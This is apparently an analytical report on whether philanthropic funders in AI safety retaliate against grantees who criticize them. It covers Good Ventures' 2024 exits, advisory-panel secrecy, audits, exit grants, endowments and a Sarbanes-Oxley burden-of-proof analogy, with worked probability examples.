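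Habryka knows the fund's grantmaking process well because he helped build it, and he is proud of that work. But he was also planning a rival platform, which gave him a reason to stress the fund's faults. Chen published an AI-edited transcript of the conversation and warns that the edits sometimes distort what a speaker meant, so the exact wording of the rule is uncertain. The fund's general advice to applicants, from March 2026, and its instructions for the 2026 round don't mention a rule about violence.

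The closest thing to a published reason is in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). In it, Survival and Flourishing Corp takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make, and says it will refuse to pass on money when it thinks a grant's dangers outweigh its benefits. It expects to refuse more AI-related grants if the world becomes more chaotic. A rule against advocating violence would fit this policy, and almost nobody would call it retaliation to refuse money to someone who encourages attacks on AI researchers.

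The rule, as Habryka describes it, is too broad. Suppose 60 applicants have written something that a hostile reader could call advocacy of violence, perhaps in a short story or a sarcastic post. The fund would lose a lot of good projects if it banned all of them, so it has to choose whom to ban. It may look harder at the old posts of people who annoy it, so a critic could lose their funding under a rule that doesn't mention criticism.

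But a ban under a stated rule is easier to investigate than an ordinary refusal. Suppose 6 of the 60 applicants had criticized the fund. If it banned three applicants at random, the chance that all three would be critics is about 1 in 1,700. Three such bans would therefore be enough to raise serious suspicion, whereas the comparison of renewals needed hundreds of cases. This works only if the fund publishes its bans and people can find similar statements by applicants it didn't ban.

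A narrower rule would do less harm. It could cover threats and calls for violence against real people, exempt fiction, let people reapply after a few years, and give the decision to someone the applicant hasn't criticized. When the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth in October 2026, it cited its values, which is a broader standard than violence. Grantees will find it hard to predict which statements conflict with a fund's values.

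Habryka also told Chen that the fund had suddenly blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organizations. About 25 groups had understood that their money was coming, and he guessed that the delayed grants totaled between $3 million and $10 million. Because the block applied to a whole category, it looks like a judgment about risk rather than a punishment of critics. PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, later got about $1.5 million in the fund's main round. But a group that lost its speculation grant after criticizing the fund would have had trouble telling whether it was being punished.

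The fund's new advisory panel creates a different risk. In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp asked trusted organizations for positive or negative opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Four of the organizations agreed to be named, including the Center for AI Safety and the research group FAR AI, and five stayed anonymous. Their opinions don't bind the company. The company tells speculators and recommenders how many opinions were positive and how many were negative. To let the organizations speak freely, it shows each one's answers only to its staff and the donors.

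Three of the four named organizations received grants in the same round, so they were advising on applicants who work in their field and compete for some of the same money. An applicant who had criticized one of them could get a negative opinion in return and never find out, because the secrecy that protects the panel from angry applicants also hides retaliation. A pledge by the fund's staff wouldn't prevent this unless the panel members made the same promise.

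### What would give a pledge force

Written reasons for refusals would make a pledge not to retaliate somewhat easier to check. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives feedback only to applicants it has recommended for funding. This saves a lot of work, but it leaves rejected critics with no stated reason to examine. If a funder wrote that a critic's team was too inexperienced, the critic could at least check whether it had just funded a less experienced one.

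A funder that wants to punish a critic can usually find a respectable reason to turn down their application, though, since most applications have some weakness. Its reasons are more convincing if it wrote them down before the criticism appeared. For instance, it could send every grantee a provisional assessment of their case for renewal halfway through the grant. If it told a group in March that renewal was likely, read the group's critical post in June and refused to renew in September, it would have to explain what had changed besides the post.

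An outside auditor with access to the files could learn much more by removing the names from refused applications and asking independent reviewers which ones deserved funding. At the funder that refuses 30 percent of critics instead of 20, a third of the refused critics should have been funded. If the reviewers made no mistakes, checking ten of the refused critics' files would give the auditor a 98 percent chance of finding at least one wrongful refusal.

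Real reviewers make mistakes. If they misjudged 15 percent of applications in each direction, they would approve about 38 percent of the refused critics and 15 percent of the other refused applicants. The auditor would then need about 55 refused files from each group, and a funder would have to consider around 180 critics to refuse 55 of them. That is fewer than 290 but still more than any funder in the field could supply. The auditor's main advantage is access to the officers' emails and notes, where one sentence about a critic could be better evidence than years of statistics.

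The funder would presumably pay the auditor, who would have a motive to be lenient. A fixed multi-year contract and a promise to publish the report whatever its findings would both reduce this problem. An intolerant funder would dislike such an audit much more than a tolerant one, so agreeing to it is a good sign of tolerance even before the auditor finds anything.

Some grantmakers outside AI safety hide applicants' names from the start. Denmark's Villum Foundation runs a program called Villum Experiment in which reviewers judge research ideas without knowing who proposed them, so they can't punish a critic unless they guess who it is. AI safety funders would have trouble copying this, because they care a great deal about an applicant's record and because the field is small enough for reviewers to guess who wrote many proposals.

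Longer grants and exit grants protect grantees even when nobody can prove retaliation. A three-year grant lets a group criticize its funder in the first year without risking its next payroll, although the risk returns as renewal approaches. An exit grant is a final payment that the funder promises to any group it stops supporting, for any reason. In the earlier example, speaking out had an expected cost of $80,000 because the grantee stood to lose $400,000. A guaranteed exit grant of $200,000 would cut the expected cost to $40,000. The grantee who valued publication at $50,000 would then publish, without trusting the funder any more than before.

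If a funder had 100 such grantees and dropped 20 a year, exit grants would cost it $4 million a year, and most of that money would go to groups it had good reasons to stop funding. The policy is only modest evidence that a funder tolerates criticism, since an intolerant funder can afford it too. A worried grantee might still prefer it to a more sincere promise that doesn't include money.

An endowment is the strongest commitment not to retaliate, because the funder permanently gives up control of the money. A group that spends 5 percent of its endowment each year would need $16 million to replace an annual grant of $800,000. It could then criticize the donor without risking that income. A donor who wanted to punish critics would hate to lose that power, so a large endowment to an organization with a record of criticizing the donor would be very strong evidence of tolerance, much stronger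 than an endowment to old friends.

In 2024 a forum commenter suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent regrantor, so that it could tell critics it didn't control the regrantor's choices. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, and that his team had politely and correctly told him it was naive, because the public would hold him responsible for the grants anyway. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported San Francisco's controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him, and a public clarification helped only a little.

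His objection is about whether an endowment would protect the donor's reputation. Grantees would still benefit from having money he couldn't take away, as Habryka roughly replied. But a donor who expects to be blamed for everything an endowed group does has a good reason not to endow one, however well he takes criticism. He would also lose the power to stop paying for bad work. The absence of endowments is therefore not a sign of intolerance. Moskovitz left open the possibility of returning to the idea if the field couldn't find enough other donors.

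### Whistleblower law and OpenAI's former staff

American law has a way of handling cases in which retaliation is hard to prove. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that people on the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS later fired him, saying it was cutting staff. Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report fraud.

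In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employee in such a case doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, but must show that the report contributed to the decision. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report.

This standard is close to this report's definition of a tolerant funder, and it puts much of the burden of proof on the side that holds the records. It also doesn't require proof of malice, which suits grantmaking because an officer may mark down a critic without noticing. Grantees have no comparable protection, because the law covers employment and nobody is entitled to a private donor's money. But a funder could promise to meet the same standard and let an outside arbiter judge whether it has.

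When evidence is thin, the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an arbiter knows only that a funder refuses 20 percent of ordinary grantees and 30 percent of critics. Each refused critic has a one in three chance of having been refused in retaliation. If critics had to prove that retaliation was more likely than not, all 30 refused critics in every hundred would lose, including the 10 who suffered retaliation. If the funder had to prove with, say, 75 percent certainty that it had not retaliated, all 30 would win, including the 20 it had rightly refused. The second rule would give the funder a strong reason to keep careful records, but the funder might also renew some weak grants to critics to avoid disputes.

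The procedure is slow, too. UBS fired Murray in 2012, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024, and in 2025 an appeals court threw out his jury award for a second time, over a different problem with the jury instructions. A three-person research group couldn't wait that long, so an arbiter for grant disputes would have to decide within weeks.

OpenAI, for example, made most of its former employees a promise they could rely on. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. Those with a written release could criticize the company without having to trust its intentions, because it had given up its legal claim against them.

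After the release, OpenAI still controlled when former employees could sell their shares, and some of them worried that the company would shut critics out of future sales. OpenAI addressed this in a separate policy change. Grantees are in a similar position even if no contract forbids criticism, because the funder decides whether to renew their grants. A funder could easily publish its standard grant agreement to show that it contains no non-disparagement clause. This would rule out one kind of pressure, but grantees would still have to guess whether criticizing the funder would hurt their chances of renewal.

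## Whether a grantmaker can speak for its donor

The people who reassure grantees usually don't own the money. A program officer can promise to judge a critic's next application fairly, but can only recommend the grant, and a donor still has to agree to pay for it. In the comments on a November 2024 post by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), Oliver Habryka asked people to stop saying that Open Philanthropy "is funding" something, because it hadn't given away any money directly. It recommended grants to donors, mainly Good Ventures. Muehlhauser agreed and said his team was already changing its wording.

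Good Ventures has described itself as having no full-time staff and relying on the recommendations of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. Grantees therefore deal mostly with people who can't make the final decision, and many never speak to the couple who make it.

### Everyone who can say no

A critic who wants a renewal may need the officer, the chief executive and the donor all to be tolerant. If a grantee puts the chances at 90, 90 and 70 percent and treats them as independent, the chance that all three are tolerant is

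0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.57.

If an intolerant funder retaliates half the time and retaliation costs $400,000, as assumed earlier, the expected cost of speaking is about $87,000. An officer who completely convinces the grantee that he or she is tolerant lowers that to $74,000. It would fall to $38,000 if the grantee were completely confident that the donor is tolerant, but most assurances come from staff.

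The three people's attitudes probably aren't independent, because donors tend to choose grantmakers who think as they do. That could raise the combined chance, but not above 70 percent, which is the chance for the donor alone.

A donor's veto also matters less if the donor never uses it, but years of deferring to a grantmaker's staff don't commit the donor to keep doing so. According to Habryka, Good Ventures had historically turned down almost nothing that Open Philanthropy referred to it, so a grantee in 2021 could reasonably have considered only how the staff would react. Moskovitz later wrote that he had deferred for a long time, "until it became too much."

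Staff also leave, and their successors may not know what they promised. Holden Karnofsky, who gave Open Philanthropy's fullest public assurance in January 2023, no longer works there. Even Habryka, who thinks the organization does harm overall, has said it would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it. At the start of 2025, almost all of Coefficient Giving's leaders were new to their roles, and three of its longest-serving AI strategists left during the year. If one officer in five leaves each year, an officer who gives an assurance at the start of a three-year grant has about a 51 percent chance of still being there when it ends.

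### The areas Good Ventures left in 2024

In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger announced on the EA Forum in June 2024 that the donor was leaving a handful of the areas it had funded through Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures said these areas made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Based on the roughly $600 million a year that Habryka cited, they received under $30 million a year, which is still a lot for the small groups it funded.

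Good Ventures explained that it had expanded too fast and that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to focus on work those leaders felt "more bought in" to. It added that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

Neither announcement listed the areas. Commenters pieced together a partial list that included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and work connected with the rationalist community around LessWrong. Berger did mention that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on digital minds, or whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, as a possible new area, and that Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it. He apologized to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise.

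Karnofsky had written 17 months earlier that Open Philanthropy tried not to penalize people for beliefs it disagreed with. That assurance had never covered Good Ventures, so grantees could lose their funding even if Open Philanthropy's staff kept to it.

Moskovitz then spent hours answering critics in the comments, which few donors who give as much would do. He wrote that he wanted "agency over our grants" and was tired of waking up to find that someone he loathed had been given a platform he had paid for. He wouldn't explain individual decisions, because he thought every extra detail gave people more to attack. He complained that if you gave effective altruists an inch, they would "fight a mile," so he would choose to explain less of his reasoning.

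Moskovitz also conceded that his decisions had a chilling effect, deferring to Habryka's sense of how Open Philanthropy's employees felt. He said he hadn't intended this and would try to mitigate it if he could. As far as he knew, nobody had lost their job over the disagreement, and many of the staff still agreed with Habryka. Habryka offered to send him examples of chilling effects as he noticed them.

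In March 2025, Moskovitz wrote in *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, a thread started in 2020, that Good Ventures could withhold funding after the fact, but only "at great community reputational cost." The next day he said he no longer planned to take part in the forum, and he later deleted his account, so grantees lost their best chance to question the donor directly.

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to recommendations on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case for now. Open Philanthropy didn't consider this a huge change, because it was already finding other donors for such work.

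### Habryka's account and the replies to it

In a footnote under lukeprog's post, Habryka said his best guess was that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could "very much influence" whether Open Philanthropy managed to get a grant approved. He thought criticizing Open Philanthropy itself would also hurt a grantee's chances with Good Ventures, but much less. He gave no example of a grant that had failed for either reason.

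He also expected Open Philanthropy's own judgment to be worse on subjects where Good Ventures had strong feelings about reputation, because the staff needed to stay in sync with their main donor. If he is right, an officer might come to think less of a critic's work without noticing why.

In the 2025 podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka told Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, even a good project had to pose an *obviously* low risk to the donor's reputation, not just a low one, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

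A grants officer with limited time to consult a donor may turn down grants the donor would have approved. Suppose the officer is considering 20 unusual grants, can discuss only five with the donor, and has reason to think the donor would approve 80 percent of them. If the officer drops the other 15, the donor would probably have approved about 12 of those. If some of the 12 were for critics, the donor could truthfully say he had never refused a critic, even though those critics had lost funding.

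Everyone involved in the podcast, including Habryka, was unhappy that it was so one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to send anyone to record a separate episode but provided a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

Lightcone's history complicates the simple contrast between tolerant staff and an intolerant donor. Lightcone runs LessWrong, and Habryka had also worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to help donors besides Jaan Tallinn give money away. By his account, Lightcone applied to Open Philanthropy in about April 2023. After six months of delays, staff unexpectedly told him that they would pay only for LessWrong, without asking how much Lightspeed would cost. Good Ventures' withdrawal cut off Lightcone altogether the following year.

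Open Philanthropy's staff seem to have made the 2023 decision. Habryka didn't think it was crazy, since Tallinn was better placed to fund Lightspeed. He was more bothered by years of conversations in which the staff, and people close to them, had discouraged him from working on either project. On this point Moskovitz, the donor, sounded more sympathetic to Habryka than Open Philanthropy had been. He replied that he was sorry to hear it, that he also wanted more donors in the field, and that he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

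Muehlhauser's side of the argument has held up fairly well. Under the post he published as lukeprog, he confirmed that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, but said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, which they did eleven months later. He also wrote that his team had consistently found other donors for such work but lacked good projects. In the previous year, Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently dropped.

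Muehlhauser and Habryka disagreed about how much donors other than Good Ventures mattered. Habryka thought Good Ventures provided at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser said this was wrong. Coefficient Giving later reported that money from other donors more than doubled in 2025, while total giving rose by over half. Other donors supplied about a fifth of the 2025 total, so their 2024 share was probably about 15 percent, and on the raw figures Muehlhauser was right. But Habryka's estimate excluded grants that the other donors would have made anyway, and nobody outside the organization can count those.

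Muehlhauser's post described recommending right-of-center work to "several funders" but didn't mention Good Ventures, the donor whose reluctance grantees needed to know about. He confirmed that reluctance only after a commenter called Jason asked whether readers should infer anything from the omission. When someone else asked which kinds of work he meant, nobody answered. Staff may well know their donor's limits without feeling free to announce them, so a grantee should notice when a reassuring statement refers only to "we" and doesn't name the donor.

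### Retaliation, priorities or association

People have explained the exits in three ways, and each would give a grantee something different to worry about.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What a grantee should fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | A harsh critic's organization lost its funding | The cuts also hit fields with no known quarrel with the donor | Criticizing the donor |
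| A change of priorities | Good Ventures said it had spread itself too thin | It described the work as valuable and left parts of several fields at once | Working in an area the donor cares little about |
| Avoiding association | Moskovitz objected to paying for platforms for people he loathed | Farmed shrimp don't fit, and he reopened funding for digital minds | Having the wrong views, speakers or friends |

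The evidence for retaliation is the weakest. Lightcone had already lost its funding when Habryka wrote that the combined grants of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy were bad for the world, so that remark can't have caused the loss. He may have said similar things earlier, and Moskovitz may have known. But in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the fund listed a grant from him to Lightcone. A vindictive donor is very unlikely to have allowed that.

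Good Ventures probably left different areas for different reasons. Moskovitz lacked conviction about insect welfare, for example, because he hadn't yet been persuaded that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He was much more critical of rationalists, whom he blamed for making room for offensive people, even at other groups' events. He wrote that he couldn't control the norms the effective altruism community chose, but he could control whether he fueled them.

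Moskovitz disliked hearing all this summarized as "PR risk". He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as limits alongside money. For example, Moskovitz, whose retaliation people feared, was himself anxious about possible retribution for his work in national politics. A commenter pointed out that most of the bad press had concerned work that Good Ventures was keeping. This gives Moskovitz's objection some support, because a donor who cared only about headlines would have made different cuts.

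If priorities explain the exits, keeping quiet wouldn't have saved anyone's grant, and the affected groups would have done better to build up savings. If association explains them, a group could probably criticize Coefficient's grants in some detail and keep its funding, then lose it for hosting a conference with a controversial speaker. It might even lose it because another group in the same community hosted one. Losing funding this way isn't retaliation in the sense used here, but it puts a grantee who wants to publish something unpopular in much the same position as a critic.

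Part of Moskovitz's explanation makes it hard to tell whether he wanted fewer focus areas because his attention was limited or as retaliation for criticism. He wrote that he was withholding details for the same reason he wanted fewer focus areas, which was to give people less to attack. He later clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, so their criticism seems to have been one of the things he was trying to reduce.

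Suppose two groups do equally good work, but one argues with the donor in public and takes up ten hours of his year, and he stops funding it because dealing with it is exhausting. He bears the group no grudge and really is short of time. But it would have kept its grant if it had stayed quiet, so he has retaliated under the definition used here. A donor who takes stress into account when choosing what to fund would have to make a deliberate effort to avoid this, though nothing shows that Moskovitz treated any particular group this way.

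### Coefficient's other donors

Open Philanthropy was already looking for more donors before it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described a major change of direction as Good Ventures approached the spending level its founders intended. By the time Open Philanthropy changed its name, its staff could take a project that one donor disliked to another donor.

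This makes their assurances more credible if the new donors act as alternatives, but not if they act as extra vetoes. In the example with the officer, chief executive and donor, suppose another donor would step in half the time when the main donor retaliated against a critic. The expected cost of speaking would fall from $87,000 to about $62,000. It wouldn't fall by half, because a second donor can't help a critic whom the staff never recommend.

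But if a grant needed the consent of five donors, each 90 percent likely to be tolerant, the chance that all five were tolerant would be 59 percent, lower than the 70 percent for the single donor in the example. A pooled fund avoids this problem if donors hand over their money before the staff choose the grants, though an offended donor could still give nothing the next year.

The new donors may also be harder to please. In 2024 Muehlhauser called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible AI funders that Open Philanthropy advised, and the other funders declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Coefficient Giving expects working with more donors to bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" toward caution. Berger wants to resist it enough to keep making some strange-looking bets. His team for working with donors has grown from two people to ten, and donors will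 presumably tell that team when a grantee embarrasses them.

Moskovitz hoped that more donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him. He thought his power came from the lack of other funding rather than from formal control, and he offered to leave the board. Habryka doubted that more donors would help, because he expected the staff to keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation even when they spent somebody else's money. He thought a large new donor would do better to hire some of the staff away. Moskovitz also had reason for doubt, because outsiders had still blamed him for what the movement did when FTX was a second large funder.

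The change has probably helped only some critics so far, because most of the money still comes from Good Ventures. People who criticize Moskovitz are a little safer than before if their work appeals to other donors, but critics of Anthropic may be less safe if its shareholders become Coefficient's new donors.

### What reaches a junior researcher

A junior researcher also needs their employer to tolerate criticism of the funder. If the employer is 60 percent likely to do so, the chance that everyone in the chain is tolerant drops from 57 percent to 34 percent. As Cremer observed in 2021, an employer can deter criticism by misjudging how the funder would react.

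A message can change as it is passed down, even when nobody is trying to frighten anyone. In the 2024 discussion, an anonymous commenter was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy's staff had heard "we are not doing" certain work anymore. Open Philanthropy replied that it was willing to support such work if other donors paid, and that it had twice invited those donors to get in touch in the announcement. The commenter accepted this but noted that former grantees had described something different, and wondered whether there had been a serious miscommunication.

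An employer's warning is weak evidence about the funder and much better evidence about the employer. Suppose four employers in five tell their staff to be careful whatever the funder has done, and the fifth stops only after seeing the funder support a harsh critic. At the rates given earlier for such grants, a researcher would hear a warning 94 percent of the time under a tolerant funder and 99 percent under an intolerant one. A researcher who was 60 percent confident that the funder was tolerant should still be 59 percent confident after hearing the warning.

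Senior people feel the pressure too. Gooen said someone at Open Philanthropy might take offense at a post, silently hold a grudge and later decline to fund the writer, who would never find out. He said this was one reason he chose his words carefully when discussing Open Philanthropy, though he thought its assurances did help build trust. Another critic, who mostly disliked its policy work, complained that people around Open Philanthropy put a lot of emphasis on "checking in" with one another before saying or doing anything. When a junior researcher checks in with several people, one nervous response can be enough to keep the researcher quiet.

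Some intermediaries report no pressure. Sarah Cheng works at the Centre for Effective Altruism on the EA Forum, where people have published much of the criticism of Open Philanthropy. In a comment on Gooen's thread, she couldn't recall anyone at Open Philanthropy ever asking her to change the forum, even though it funded her employer. She warned that her experience might not be typical, partly because the Centre's chief executive used to work at Open Philanthropy.

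Signals differ in whether a junior researcher can see them and whether they would calm a frightened employer:

| Signal | Can the researcher see it without the employer's help? | Would it calm the employer? |
|---|---|---|
| A private assurance to the director | No | Somewhat |
| A public invitation to criticize | Yes | Hardly |
| A grant to a harsh critic | Yes, if the critic's posts and the grant are both public | Yes, if the critic's group depended on the funder as heavily |
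| A multi-year grant to the employer | Usually | Yes, until renewal approaches |
| A published promise not to hold employees' own writing against their employer | Yes | Somewhat, if the donor signs it too |
| A fellowship paid directly to the researcher | Yes | No, but the researcher depends on the employer less |

Private assurances are probably the most common of these invitations between funders and the directors of organizations, and they are the only kind that researchers can't see. A director may repeat an assurance, but a researcher who has watched that director tone down a report for fear of the same funder has little reason to believe it.

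A funder could get around a frightened employer by paying researchers directly. A year's fellowship would let someone publish a critical paper that their director had asked them to drop. But when it ended, they would need a renewal or a new job, quite possibly at an organization funded by the same donor.
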